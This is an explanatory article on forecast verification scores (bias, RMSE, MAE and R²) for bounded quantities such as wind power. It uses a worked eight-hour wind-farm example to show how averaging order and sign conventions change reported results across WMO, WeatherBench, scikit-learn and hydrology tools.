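# Accuracy metrics for forecasts of bounded physical quantities: R², bias and root-mean-square error

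## What do R², bias and RMSE measure, and what is a bounded quantity?

Weather services, power companies and river authorities forecast physical quantities and later compare the forecasts with what happened. Meteorologists call this comparison forecast verification. For a quantity on a continuous scale, they usually summarize the results with a few averages, and three are common. The mean bias is the average error with its sign kept, so forecasts that were too high offset forecasts that were too low. The root-mean-square error (RMSE) is a typical error size that gives more weight to large errors than to small ones. The coefficient of determination, R², depends on how large the squared errors are relative to the variation in the observations.

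R², bias and RMSE come from general statistics, and their formulas include no physical limits. Many of the quantities people most want to forecast have such limits. A wind farm's output and a river's depth cannot fall below zero, and cloud cover cannot exceed 100%.

### The forecast and the value it is checked against

A time series is a sequence of values of one quantity at successive times, such as a wind farm's hourly output. A time-series forecast predicts later values in the sequence. The lead time is the gap between when a forecast is issued and the time it refers to, and it ranges from minutes to days. *On tracking varying bounds when forecasting bounded time series* (Pierrot and Pinson, 2023) forecasts the output of the Anholt offshore wind farm in Denmark ten minutes ahead. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025)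 describes a model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) that forecasts up to ten days ahead in six-hour steps, starting each new step from its own previous output. Errors generally grow with lead time, so a score means little unless the reader knows which lead time it covers.

Some systems forecast a range of possible values with probabilities attached. Bias, RMSE and R² need a single value for each time, called a point forecast, so the forecaster has to pick one. For wind farms off the Belgian coast, *Probabilistic Wind Power Forecasting with Tree-Based Machine Learning and Weather Ensembles* (2026) evaluates seven percentiles, from the 5th to the 95th, and uses the middle one, the median, as the point forecast.

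The forecast is compared with an observation, which sometimes comes from a meter. *Geographic variability in reanalysis wind speed biases* (Wang, Warder and colleagues, 2025) compares simulated output for 319 British and Northern Irish wind farms with half-hourly records from the electricity market and monthly certificates for renewable generation. A rain gauge or thermometer covers only one spot, so meteorologists also use an "analysis", an estimate of the state of the whole atmosphere that blends measurements with a short model forecast. The Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA), in *Verification Indices*, accepts either an observation or an analysis for verification. ECMWF, in *Score definitions and requirements*, asks for scores against both, except for sea-level pressure.

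Observations are not exactly the truth. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) verification guide, published through the *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, lists faulty instruments, thin sampling and mismatches of scale among the sources of observation error. According to the guide, most people ignore these errors most of the time, which is tolerable as long as they are much smaller than the expected forecast errors.

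### Quantities with limits

A bounded quantity has a physical minimum, a physical maximum, or both. Wind power is zero when there is no wind and levels off in strong wind at the nominal capacity, the most that the turbines are built to deliver. Relative humidity, the water vapour in the air as a share of what the air would contain at saturation, runs from 0 to 100 per cent, apart from slight excesses inside clouds. Cloud cover, the fraction of the sky covered by cloud, has the same limits. River flow and rainfall cannot fall below zero but have no fixed maximum.

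Observations fall within these limits automatically, but forecasts must be constrained to do so. Earlier versions of AIFS often produced negative rainfall, which Moldovan and colleagues corrected with a final step that depends on the type of bound. For total precipitation and runoff, this step replaces negative values with zero. For cloud cover and soil moisture, it also replaces values above 1 with 1.

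Real soil saturates well below that ceiling of 1, because the model expresses soil moisture as the volume of water in a given volume of soil, and water can occupy only the pores. For solar energy, the classification depends on the modeller. AIFS gives sunlight at the surface a lower bound but no upper bound, whereas Pierrot and Pinson treat solar generation as having a maximum that changes with the time of day and the season.

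The upper bound on wind power can also change over time. When a grid operator orders a farm to hold back output (curtailment), the farm's effective maximum drops below its capacity, and the forecaster may have no reliable record of the order. Pierrot and Pinson therefore estimate the upper bound from the data as they go along. They also assume that lowering the upper bound compresses the whole distribution of possible outputs, which is a stronger assumption than that it only cuts off the top.

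Another way to keep forecasts within their limits is to change the scale before forecasting. Hyndman's *Forecasting within limits* uses logarithms when a quantity must stay positive. When it must stay between a minimum a and a maximum b, the paper uses log((x − a)/(b − x)), which stretches the interval over the whole number line. Any forecast on the stretched scale falls between a and b when converted back. The method has trouble with observations exactly on a limit, such as the zero output of a wind farm in calm weather, because the logarithm is then infinite. Replacing impossible forecasts with the nearest possible value avoids that problem.

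Observations also cluster at the limits. Weather stations report clear skies and complete overcast more often than intermediate amounts of cloud, so a histogram of observed cloud cover is U-shaped.

### Eight hours at a wind farm

A small invented example shows how the scores work. A wind farm has four calm hours and four windy ones, and a forecaster issues a point forecast for each hour. Output and forecasts are percentages of the farm's installed capacity, so 0 and 100 are the physical limits. The farm's output is 0 in hour 1 and 100 in hour 7.

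| Hour | Wind | Observed (o) | Forecast (f) | Error (e = f − o) | Squared error | Squared distance of o from its mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calm | 0 | 5 | +5 | 25 | 1,806.25 |
| 2 | Calm | 5 | 10 | +5 | 25 | 1,406.25 |
| 3 | Calm | 10 | 5 | −5 | 25 | 1,056.25 |
| 4 | Calm | 5 | 10 | +5 | 25 | 1,406.25 |
| 5 | Windy | 50 | 65 | +15 | 225 | 56.25 |
| 6 | Windy | 90 | 75 | −15 | 225 | 2,256.25 |
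| 7 | Windy | 100 | 85 | −15 | 225 | 3,306.25 |
| 8 | Windy | 80 | 65 | −15 | 225 | 1,406.25 |
| Sum | | 340 | 320 | −20 | 1,000 | 12,700 |

Percentages of capacity are easy to confuse with percentages of the observed value. In hour 3 the farm produced 10 per cent of its capacity and the forecast was 5 per cent, so the error is −5 per cent of capacity but −50 per cent of the observed value. Errors expressed as percentages of capacity can be compared between farms of different sizes and are simple to convert into power. The average farm in *Probabilistic Wind Power Forecasting with Tree-Based Machine Learning and Weather Ensembles* has a capacity of about 250 megawatts (MW), so 1 per cent is about 2.5 MW.

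### Error and bias

The forecast error is the forecast minus the observation, e = f − o, so a positive error means the forecast was too high. ECMWF, JMA, the US National Weather Service (in its *Glossary Forecast Verification Metrics*) and the textbook chapter *Error measures* all use this order, though some authors reverse it.

The bias, or mean error, is the sum of the errors divided by their number n:

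Bias = (1/n) Σ e = −20 / 8 = −2.5

On average the forecast was too low by 2.5 per cent of capacity, or 6.25 MW at a 250 MW farm, though no single hour had an error of that size. The forecast was too high in four hours and too low in the other four. The bias is negative because the low misses add up to 50 percentage points and the high ones to 30. Bias shows whether forecasts are too high or too low on average, but it lets errors in opposite directions cancel. The National Weather Service glossary warns that a forecast can get a perfect score of zero through compensating errors.

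Each hour counts equally in this average. Scores for a global map need weights because the boxes of a latitude-longitude grid shrink towards the poles. Both ECMWF and JMA multiply each point's contribution by the cosine of its latitude so that the many small polar boxes do not dominate the result.

### The size of the errors

Squaring an error removes its sign, so errors can no longer cancel. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squares:

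MSE = (1/n) Σ e² = 1,000 / 8 = 125

Its unit is awkward, per cent of capacity squared. The square root restores the original unit and gives the RMSE:

RMSE = √MSE = √125 = 11.18

At a 250 MW farm, an RMSE of 11.18% of capacity is about 28 MW. Squaring gives larger errors more weight. A windy-hour error of 15% of capacity is three times as large as a calm-hour error of 5% but contributes nine times as much to the sum of squared errors, so the windy hours supply 900 of the total 1,000. RMSE measures the size of the errors but doesn't show whether the forecasts ran high or low.

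The square of the RMSE equals the square of the bias plus the variance of the errors, which is their average squared distance from the bias (JMA). In this example, 125 = 6.25 + 118.75. Raising every forecast by 2.5 would remove the bias but lower the RMSE only from 11.18 to 10.90, because nearly all the error is scatter from hour to hour, which no constant correction can remove.

The mean absolute error (MAE) drops the signs without squaring:

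MAE = (1/n) Σ |e| = 80 / 8 = 10

Like RMSE, MAE measures the size of errors but not their direction, but it weights every unit of error equally. RMSE is never smaller than MAE. In *Mean Absolute Error (MAE) and Root Mean Squared Error (RMSE)*, the meteorological training project EUMeTrain recommends reading the two together, because they are equal only when all the errors have the same size, and the gap widens as the sizes become more uneven. The difference between their squares is exactly the variance of the error sizes. In the example, where half the errors have size 5 and half have size 15, that difference is 125 − 10² = 25.

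These formulas do not use the limits at 0 and 100. The WMO guide applies the same formulas to ten daily temperature forecasts, including one for a day that reached only −1 °C, and obtains a mean error of 0.8 °C, an MAE of 2.8 °C and an RMSE of 3.2 °C. RMSE cannot be used to judge whether 3.2 °C is a better result than 11.18 per cent of capacity, because the units differ.

### R²

R² gets rid of the units by dividing one sum of squares by another. The numerator is the sum of the squared errors. The denominator is the sum of the squared distances of the observations from their own mean, ō, which in the example is 340 / 8 = 42.5:

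R² = 1 − Σ e² / Σ (o − ō)² = 1 − 1,000 / 12,700 = 0.921

The denominator is the total squared error from forecasting 42.5 for every hour, which would give an RMSE of 39.84. The actual forecasts have about 8 per cent of that squared error, so R² is about 0.92. Perfect forecasts score 1, the constant forecast scores 0, and any forecasts with a larger squared error than the constant forecast score below zero. Some authors use the name R² for a different number, the squared correlation between forecasts and observations.

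R² therefore measures the size of the errors relative to how much the observations varied. It does not show how large the errors were in megawatts, or whether the forecasts were too high or too low. If both the errors and the variations in output were half as large, R² would still be 0.921. The same formula gives about 0.80 for the WMO temperature forecasts, but much of the difference comes from how widely the wind farm's output varied between calm and windy hours.

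Wind-power researchers have long wanted a common set of scores. Madsen, Pinson and colleagues proposed an evaluation protocol and simple reference models in *Standardizing the performance evaluation of short-term wind prediction models*. More recently, in *Standardized Error Evaluation and Decoupling Method for Wind Power Forecasting*, Yan and Li (2025) recommended MAE as a share of capacity to measure the average error, RMSE as a share of capacity where large errors matter, and mean bias to show whether forecasts are too high or too low overall.

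The description of R² as the ability to capture the real trend pattern is looser than the formula. A forecast of exactly half the observed output in each of the eight hours would rise and fall in step with the farm's output, yet its R² would be only 0.47. Its bias would be −21.25, showing that the forecast was too low.

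## Why are the squared errors averaged before the square root is taken?

Taking the square roots before averaging would give the MAE instead of the RMSE, because the square root of a single squared error is the size of that error. For the eight hours at the wind farm, the MAE is 10 and the RMSE is 11.18.

Forecasters often do part of the averaging after the square root, by computing an RMSE for each month, site or forecast run and then averaging those RMSEs into one headline figure. When the groups are the same size, that figure lies between the MAE and the RMSE of all the errors together, and its value depends on how the forecaster grouped the data.

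### Two results from the same eight errors

In the four calm hours every error has a size of 5 per cent of capacity, so the MSE is 25 and the RMSE is 5. In the four windy hours every error has a size of 15, so the MSE is 225 and the RMSE is 15. There are two ways to combine them:

Average of the RMSEs = (5 + 15) / 2 = 10

Pooled RMSE = √((25 + 225) / 2) = √125 = 11.18

Only the second matches the RMSE of all eight hours. The first equals the MAE here because all the errors within a group are the same size, which would rarely happen in real data.

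The same eight hours can also be paired so that each pair has one calm hour and one windy one, with hour 1 matched to hour 5, hour 2 to hour 6, and so on. Each pair then has an RMSE of √((25 + 225) / 2) = 11.18, so the average of the four RMSEs is also 11.18. When the hours are paired in time order (1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on), the four RMSEs are 5, 5, 15 and 15, and their average is again 10. The average changes with the pairing even though the forecasts and observations are the same, while the pooled RMSE is 11.18 however the hours are grouped.

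The bias, MAE and MSE of separate groups can be averaged to give the overall value, but the RMSE cannot, because of its square root. The calm hours have a bias of +2.5 and the windy hours a bias of −7.5, which average to the overall −2.5. The two MAEs, 5 and 15, average to the overall 10, and the two MSEs, 25 and 225, average to the overall 125. Meteorologists call the bias and the MAE linear scores because they combine in this way. The two RMSEs, 5 and 15, average to 10, but the overall RMSE is √125, or about 11.2.

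The square root only restores the unit, so it can be taken last. *Root Mean Squared Error (RMSE)*, a tutorial for the Python verification package `scores`, compares a global temperature forecast with an analysis for 24 November 2022. It first averages the squared errors to get an overall mean squared error of 6.06, then takes the square root to get an RMSE of 2.46.

### How far apart the two results can be

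For groups of equal size, the average of their RMSEs cannot exceed the pooled RMSE. The graph of the square root bends downwards, so by Jensen's inequality the root of an average is at least as large as the average of the roots.

A short calculation proves it and also gives the size of the gap. Write R for the RMSE of a group and R̄ for the average of these RMSEs. The variance of the group RMSEs is the average of (R − R̄)², and multiplying out the square gives:

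Variance of R = average of R² − R̄²

The average of R² is the average of the group MSEs, which is the pooled MSE. Therefore:

Pooled MSE − (average RMSE)² = variance of the group RMSEs

For the wind farm this is 125 − 10² = 25. The group RMSEs, 5 and 15, each lie 5 away from their average, so their variance is also 25. A variance cannot be negative, so the average of the group RMSEs cannot be larger than the overall RMSE. The two are equal only when every group has the same RMSE, as with the mixed pairs.

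Groups of unequal size need weights. If a group has n cases, its squared errors add up to n × RMSE², and the pooled RMSE is the square root of the total divided by the number of cases:

Pooled RMSE = √(Σ n·RMSE² / Σ n)

Suppose the farm's forecasts for a thirty-day month have an RMSE of 5 over 600 calm hours and 15 over 120 windy hours. The squared errors total 600 × 25 + 120 × 225 = 42,000. Dividing by 720 hours gives an MSE of 58.33 and a pooled RMSE of 7.64.

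The plain average of 5 and 15 is still 10, which is now higher than the pooled RMSE of 7.64. This is consistent with Jensen's inequality, which compares averages made with the same weights. The plain average gives the group of 120 windy hours the same weight as the group of 600 calm ones. Weighting by hours gives an average RMSE of 6.67, which is below 7.64 as the inequality requires. An unweighted average of RMSEs from groups of unequal size can therefore be higher or lower than the pooled RMSE, and a reader who knows only the average cannot tell which.

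The formula also works on published figures, as long as the source gives the number of cases and enough digits. Squaring magnifies rounding error. An RMSE of 11.18 squares to 124.99, but the same RMSE rounded to 11 squares to 121.

### How the order can reverse a ranking

Whether the average is taken before or after the square root can change which forecast scores better. Suppose the wind-farm forecast P has an RMSE of 5 in calm hours and 15 in windy ones, a rival forecast Q has an RMSE of 10.5 in both, and there are as many calm hours as windy ones. Averaging the two RMSEs gives 10 for P and 10.5 for Q, so P scores better. Averaging the squared errors over all hours and then taking the square root gives about 11.2 for P and 10.5 for Q, so Q scores better.

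| Forecast | Calm RMSE | Windy RMSE | Average of the RMSEs | Sum of squared errors | Pooled RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 15 | 10 | 1,000 | 11.18 |
| Q | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 882 | 10.5 |

P has a lower average RMSE than its rival but a higher pooled RMSE. The same reversal would happen against any rival with a constant RMSE between 10 and 11.18.

Choosing RMSE over MAE gives large errors extra weight, and averaging separate RMSEs removes part of that weight. Suppose P's forecaster can remove 40 units of squared error from either the calm or the windy hours. The pooled RMSE falls from 11.18 to 10.95 in both cases, because the total squared error drops from 1,000 to 960. The average of the RMSEs falls by 0.56 if the calm hours improve but by only 0.17 if the windy ones do. A developer who tunes a model on the averaged figure therefore has an incentive to improve the hours that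 are already accurate.

Pooled RMSE also has the advantage of ranking forecasts in the same order as MSE on the same set of cases, because the square root preserves order. Any property of MSE as a way of ranking forecasts therefore also holds for pooled RMSE. For example, the scores tutorial mentions that a model trained to minimize MSE or RMSE learns to forecast the mean of the possible outcomes.

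### The WMO rule

Weather centres exchange their scores under common rules that take the square root after averaging. The *Manual on the WMO Integrated Processing and Prediction System* (WMO, 2023) sets out how centres should turn daily scores into monthly and annual ones. They should average the linear scores, mean error and mean absolute error, directly, but "Non-linear scores shall be transformed to appropriate linear measure for averaging". Centres should therefore average the MSE instead of the RMSE, and apply a Z-transform to correlations before averaging them.

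WMO's *Standardized Verification of Deterministic NWP Products* (2012), on numerical weather prediction (NWP), or forecasting by computer simulation of the atmosphere, already had the same two replacements, with "should" in place of "shall". The change followed a wider revision of the procedures. In the same year, WMO's *Coordination Group on Forecast Verification (CG-FV) Final Report* (2012) listed the effect of the time-averaging method among the things ECMWF had checked when comparing its old and new scores.

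The current wording is in the 2023 edition, updated in June 2024, and may change. *Notification of the fourth session* (Saulo, 2026) lists amendments to the manual on the provisional agenda for the WMO infrastructure commission's session of 23–27 November 2026, but does not name the parts concerned. The commission proposed the 2024 changes and WMO's Executive Council approved them, so a commission session alone would probably not alter the rule.

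The square root also comes last within a single forecast. ECMWF, the lead centre for collecting these scores, multiplies each squared error by its weight, divides the total by the sum of the weights, and then takes the root. This is the formula for unequal groups, with the cosine of latitude in place of n. In comparisons with weather stations or balloon soundings, every observation has equal weight.

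Together, the two steps give the same result as pooling all the squared errors when every forecast covers the same grid. The results differ slightly when the number of observations changes from day to day, because the rule gives each daily MSE equal weight, so a day with 400 soundings counts as much as a day with 500. Centres also report separate averages for forecasts that start at 0000 and 1200 UTC.

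#### Averaging correlations

A correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely two series follow a straight-line relationship, and it must lie between −1 and 1. Near the limits equal steps do not mean equal changes. Going from 0.98 to 0.99 halves the remaining distance to a perfect score, and going from 0.50 to 0.51 barely changes it. The Z-transform, which statisticians credit to Ronald Fisher, stretches the scale near the limits:

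z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

The z value of a correlation r is half of Hyndman's transformation for a quantity between a minimum and a maximum, with −1 and 1 as the limits. The forecaster converts each correlation to z, averages the z values, and converts the average back with r = (e²ᶻ − 1) / (e²ᶻ + 1).

If two days have correlations of 0.60 and 0.98, their plain average is 0.79. The Z-transform converts them to 0.693 and 2.298, which average to 1.495, and converting back gives 0.90. For positive correlations, the Z-transform always moves the average up, towards the better days. Averaging the daily MSEs before taking the square root also gives a higher figure than averaging the daily RMSEs, but a higher RMSE is worse, so this method gives more weight to the bad days.

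The average of the groups' MSEs, with the right weights, is exactly the MSE of all the cases together. But averaging z values and converting the result back to a correlation generally does not give the correlation of all the cases, which also depends on how the mean forecasts and observations differ between groups. R² has a similar problem. A correlation of exactly 1 also has an infinite z, just as Hyndman's logarithm fails for an observation exactly on a physical limit.

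#### Scores for single stations

For weather at the ground, including the bounded quantities relative humidity and total cloud cover, WMO asks centres for a separate mean error, MAE and RMSE at each station and leaves users to combine the stations. A user who wants one RMSE for a country has to choose whether to average before or after taking the square root. Averaging first is better, and it is easy because WMO's manual requires each station to have data for at least 90 per cent of the period and centres to report error scores to at least four significant digits.

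The 90 per cent threshold keeps the number of cases at each station similar. The largest difference it allows is between a station with complete records and one with 90 per cent of them. If their RMSEs are 5 and 15 respectively, the pooled RMSE is 10.94 when the stations are weighted by number of cases and 11.18 when they are weighted equally. Averaging the two RMSEs gives 10, so in this case taking the root before or after averaging changes the result more than the missing records do.

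### WeatherBench's change of definition

The best-documented switch from one order to the other comes from machine learning. WeatherBench is a public benchmark for global weather forecasts, which researchers use to compare AI models with conventional ones. Its first version, from 2020, took a square root for each forecast time and then averaged over time. Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues (2023), in *WeatherBench 2*, moved the time average inside the root to match WMO and ECMWF:

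RMSE = √(average over all times and grid points of w·(f − o)²)

where w is the latitude weight. They computed the RMSE both ways and found that the results differed by less than 2 per cent on average.

The variance formula explains why the difference was so small. Dividing it through by the square of the average RMSE gives:

Pooled RMSE / average RMSE = √(1 + c²)

where c is the standard deviation of the separate RMSEs divided by their average. The gap therefore depends only on how much the RMSEs vary relative to their own size.

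| Standard deviation of the RMSEs as a share of their average (c) | Pooled RMSE exceeds the average RMSE by |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 2.0% |
| 30% | 4.4% |
| 50% (the wind farm) | 11.8% |
| 100% | 41.4% |

A gap under 2 per cent means that the RMSEs of individual global forecasts typically varied by no more than about a fifth of their average. That is plausible for a whole-Earth map, because WeatherBench 2's 1.5-degree grid has nearly 30,000 points, and on any day some of them lie under storms and others under settled weather. The benchmark also scores each lead time separately, which removes the largest source of variation, the growth of errors with lead time.

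The 2 per cent figure does not apply to a single wind farm or river gauge, where errors are not averaged with those from other regions. In a calm week, a wind farm's output and a sensible forecast both stay near zero, so the weekly RMSE is tiny. In a stormy week it can be several times as large. The RMSE of rainfall forecasts in a dry climate varies even more. If nine days in ten are dry, with an RMSE of 0, and the tenth has an RMSE of 10 mm, then the average of the daily RMSEs is 1 mm and the pooled RMSE is √(100 / 10) = 3.16 mm, more than three times as much.

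Even for global maps, the change matters when comparing scores from different papers. The older definition gives a lower RMSE, so a model scored that way has a small advantage over one scored by the newer definition. Rasp and colleagues cite a test in which the starting hours of the forecasts changed the RMSE of GraphCast, a machine-learning model from Google DeepMind, by up to 5 per cent. The definition has a smaller effect, but it is also unrelated to the quality of the model.

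A paper that cites WeatherBench for its RMSE may use either of two definitions. *Task-Adaptive Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Weather Foundation Models* (2025), which adapts large pre-trained weather models to new tasks, cites WeatherBench for a formula that takes a root for every forecast and averages the roots, as the first version of WeatherBench did. *Signature Kernel Scoring Rule* (2025), which proposes a new score for probability forecasts, describes WeatherBench's RMSE as following ECMWF and WMO, which fits only the second version. A reader has to check in the formula whether the sum over forecasts is inside the root or in front of it.

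WeatherBench 2 adopted only part of the WMO rule. It averages daily anomaly correlations (the correlations between forecast and observed departures from the normal climate) without first applying a Z-transform.

### Batches and software defaults

Machine-learning programs process data in batches, small sets of examples that fit into a computer's memory together, so the square root can be taken for each example before averaging over the batch. *Aardvark weather* (2024), which describes a system that forecasts from raw observations without a conventional weather model, defines its global RMSE this way. For temperature at weather stations, it averages the squared errors over all the stations in an example, takes the root, and then averages the roots over the batch.

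A root for each element at least gives a result that does not depend on the size of the batches, as long as every element ends up with equal weight. A root for each whole batch is worse. Take the eight hours in time order:

| Batch size | RMSE of each batch | Average of the batch RMSEs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 15, 15, 15, 15 | 10 |
| 3 | 5, 12.58, 15 | 10.86 |
| 4 | 5, 15 | 10 |
| 8 | 11.18 | 11.18 |

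With batches of three, the last batch has two hours, and the plain average gives those two as much weight as the three in each other batch. Shuffling the hours before batching would change the figures again. The program can avoid this by keeping a running total of the squared errors and a count of the cases, here 1,000 and 8, then dividing the total by the count and taking one square root at the end.

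Software can also change the order of averaging and taking the root between releases. The Python machine-learning library scikit-learn can score a model that predicts several quantities, or outputs, at once. Until 2020 it averaged the outputs' MSEs and then took the root. The release notes in scikit-learn's *Version 0.23* (2020) list this as a bug, and since then the function has averaged the outputs' RMSEs. For two outputs with RMSEs of 5 and 15, the update would lower the score from 11.18 to 10, an apparent improvement of more than 10 per cent with no change in the forecasts.

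The fix is reasonable because the function is meant to return an average over outputs, and it avoids adding squared metres per second to squared percentages. But an average of 2 metres per second and 11 per cent is also meaningless, so neither order of averaging and taking the root is much use until the outputs share a scale.

| Definition | Inside the square root | Averaged after the square root |
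|---|---|---|
| WMO | All points in a forecast and all forecasts in the period | Nothing |
| WeatherBench, first version | All grid points in one forecast | Forecast times |
| WeatherBench 2 (Rasp and colleagues) | All grid points and forecast times | Nothing |
| *Task-Adaptive Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Weather Foundation Models* | All grid points in one forecast | Forecasts |
| *Aardvark weather* | All grid points or stations in one batch element | Batch elements |
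| scikit-learn, after the fix | All cases for one output | Outputs |

### The case for averaging separate RMSEs

One reason people average RMSEs is to give each site equal weight. If farm A reports every half-hour and farm B every hour, pooling all the records gives A twice the weight of B. With an RMSE of 5 at A and 15 at B, the pooled RMSE is √((2 × 25 + 225) / 3) = 9.57, which an operator who cares equally about both farms may well consider too low. Averaging the two RMSEs gives 10.

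The operator can still weight the two sites equally without averaging their RMSEs, by averaging the two MSEs and then taking the root, which gives 11.18. Averaging the RMSEs both weights the sites equally and takes the root before averaging, but these are separate choices.

Differences in scale are a better argument for averaging the farms' RMSEs instead of pooling their squared errors. Suppose a 250 MW farm and a 25 MW farm both have an RMSE of 11.18 per cent of capacity, or 27.95 MW and 2.80 MW. In megawatts, the small farm contributes only 1 per cent of the squared error. If its RMSE doubled, the pooled RMSE would rise by only about 1.5 per cent, from 19.86 to 20.16 MW, which would be easy to miss. The average of the two RMSEs would rise by 9 per cent.

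Averaging RMSEs therefore reduces the problem, but dividing by capacity first removes it. The two farms then start with equal errors relative to capacity, and the same deterioration raises the pooled RMSE from 11.18 to 17.68 per cent of capacity. *Signature Kernel Scoring Rule* also normalizes its RMSE to compare different weather variables, and warns that outliers in the observations can make the error for a variable look too small. A fixed physical maximum, such as installed capacity, avoids this because it does not depend on the sample.

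The remaining argument for averaging the daily RMSEs is that a user who receives one forecast a day may want to know its usual RMSE, which the pooled RMSE does not give. The average of the daily RMSEs is a natural estimate of the next forecast's RMSE, but it describes a typical day less well. If nine days have an RMSE of 5 and one has 25, the average is 7, which matches none of the days. The median is 5 and the pooled RMSE is 9.22, and together they give a fair idea of a forecast that is usually good and occasionally poor.

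Separate daily scores are also needed to estimate how far a result might be due to chance. WMO suggests a block bootstrap, which repeatedly draws three-day blocks at random from the record, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the score each time to see how much it varies. It uses blocks because errors on neighbouring days tend to be alike. Although the daily scores are stored separately, each recomputed RMSE can still come from the average of the daily MSEs.

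A reader can sometimes recover the pooled RMSE from an average of RMSEs. Papers often give the mean of several RMSEs with their standard deviation, such as 10 ± 5. If the groups are the same size, the pooled RMSE is √(10² + 5²) = 11.18. This formula requires the standard deviation calculated by dividing by the number of groups, G. Many programs divide by G − 1 instead, and for two groups with RMSEs of 5 and 15 they would print 7.07 rather than 5. The reader can correct for this by multiplying the square of the printed figure by (G − 1) / G before adding it. A reader who has neither the standard deviation nor the separate RMSEs cannot calculate the pooled value.

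## Does a positive bias mean the forecast was too high or too low?

A positive bias means the forecasts were too high on average if bias is defined as forecast minus observation, and too low if it is defined as observation minus forecast. Both definitions are common, sometimes within a single field. The eight wind-farm forecasts averaged 40 per cent of capacity and the observed output averaged 42.5 per cent, so their bias is −2.5 percentage points under the first definition and +2.5 under the second.

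### Who subtracts what

Weather centres such as ECMWF calculate bias as forecast minus observation, so a positive bias means the forecast was too high on average. Rasp and colleagues use the same order in WeatherBench 2, and *Task-Adaptive Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Weather Foundation Models* explains a positive mean bias as systematic overestimation. In solar forecasting, the software for *SolarBench* (Nie, Campbell and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for predictions of sunlight up to two hours ahead, also computes the mean bias error as predicted minus observed.

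Statisticians usually calculate a forecast's error as the observation minus the forecast. This matches the definition of a residual in a statistical model, which is the observation minus the fitted value. *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, a set of University of New Mexico course slides that follows Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's forecasting textbook, uses the same order for forecasts of new data. By the textbook's convention, the wind farm's errors average +2.5.

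Some energy forecasters also define the error as actual minus forecast. *Influences in Forecast Errors for Wind and Photovoltaic Power* (Schreiber, Buschin and Sick, 2019) does so for 54 wind farms and 114 solar installations in Germany. The paper mostly analyses squared errors, so the sign convention has little effect on its results. But a reader comparing the signed errors of the German solar installations with the mean bias errors from SolarBench would have to reverse the signs of one set first.

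### The arguments for each order

Green and Tashman (2008) asked members of the International Institute of Forecasters the question in their title, *Should We Define Forecast Error as E = F − A or E = A − F?*, where F is the forecast and A is the actual value. When they introduced a second survey in *Percentage Error*, Green and Tashman (2009) described the arguments for both definitions as good.

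*Error measures* sets out the main reasons for choosing each sign convention. Defining error as forecast minus actual agrees with everyday speech, because an over-forecast gets a positive error. Defining it as actual minus forecast simplifies the algebra of models, because the actual value is then the forecast plus the error.

The choice of sign matters most in methods that use the last error to adjust the next forecast. Exponential smoothing, for example, moves each new forecast part of the way towards the latest observation. In hour 5 the wind-farm forecast was 65 and the output was 50. With observation minus forecast, the error is −15, and a method that corrects a fifth of each error adds 0.2 × (−15) to 65 to get a next forecast of 62. With forecast minus observation, the error is +15 and the method has to subtract. For this reason, the textbook that contains *Error measures* uses forecast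 minus actual in that chapter and actual minus forecast in its chapter on exponential smoothing.

For judging finished forecasts, bias is better defined as forecast minus observation, because people who use forecasts want to know whether they were too high or too low. A positive bias then means the forecasts were too high. But it matters more that everyone uses the same definition than which one they choose. A power trader who gets one bias from a weather centre and another from a statistician can safely combine them only after checking both formulas.

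### Percent bias in hydrology

Hydrologists often express bias as a percentage of the observed total. Moriasi, Arnold and colleagues (2007), in *Model Evaluation Guidelines for Systematic Quantification of Accuracy in Watershed Simulations*, recommended this percent bias (PBIAS) as one of three statistics for judging models of river catchments:

PBIAS = 100 × Σ(o − f) / Σo

where f is the simulated value. Positive values therefore mean that the model underestimated the flow.

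hydroGOF's *Percent Bias*, the help page for a function in an R software package for hydrologists, gives the same name to a formula with the opposite sign:

PBIAS = 100 × Σ(f − o) / Σo

One example on the help page has the whole numbers from 1 to 10 as observations and 2 to 11 as simulated values, so every simulated value is too high by 1. The errors add up to 10 and the observations to 55. The function returns +18.2 per cent, while the formula in Moriasi and colleagues gives −18.2 per cent.

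The R package metrica also uses the opposite sign convention. Its help page for the percentage bias error, *PBE function*, describes negative values as overestimation, as Moriasi does.

The observation-first order probably comes from calibration, in which hydrologists adjust a model's settings until its output matches past measurements. *Toward improved calibration of hydrologic models* (Gupta, Sorooshian and Yapo, 1998) lists the measures that the US National Weather Service used to calibrate its soil-moisture model. The bias in that list is measured flow minus modelled flow, although the paper itself defines the residual as model minus data. The Weather Service's verification glossary puts the forecast first, so the agency has used both orders.

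Moriasi and colleagues' PBIAS is negative for overprediction, but they also discuss the logarithm of the predicted value divided by the observed value, which is positive. For the hydroGOF example, with a predicted total of 65 and an observed total of 55, the logarithm is +0.17 and their PBIAS is −18.2.

A reversed sign can go unnoticed because the usual thresholds are symmetric. Moriasi and colleagues rate a streamflow simulation as satisfactory when its PBIAS is within ±25 per cent and its other scores are good enough. A PBIAS of 18.2 per cent therefore gets the same rating whether the model simulates too much streamflow or too little. The mistake matters when someone uses the sign to change the model or correct its output.

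| Source | Order of subtraction | Meaning of a positive bias |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | Forecast − observation | Too high |
| Rasp and colleagues | Forecast − observation | Too high |
| Nie and colleagues | Forecast − observation | Too high |
| hydroGOF | Forecast − observation | Too high |
| University of New Mexico | Observation − forecast | Too low |
| Schreiber and colleagues | Observation − forecast | Too low |
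| Moriasi and colleagues | Observation − forecast | Too low |
| *PBE function* | Observation − forecast | Too low |

### Correcting a forecast with the wrong sign

The simplest correction for bias shifts every forecast by the same amount. The forecaster subtracts the bias if it was calculated as forecast minus observation, and adds it if it was calculated as observation minus forecast. Suppose a statistician uses observation minus forecast and reports a bias of +2.5, but the wind farm's operator reads it as an over-forecast and lowers every forecast by 2.5. The forecasts were already 2.5 too low on average, and they are now 5 too low.

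| Correction | Bias afterwards (f − o) | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.5 | 11.18 |
| Add 2.5 (right) | 0 | 10.90 |
| Subtract 2.5 (wrong) | −5.0 | 11.99 |

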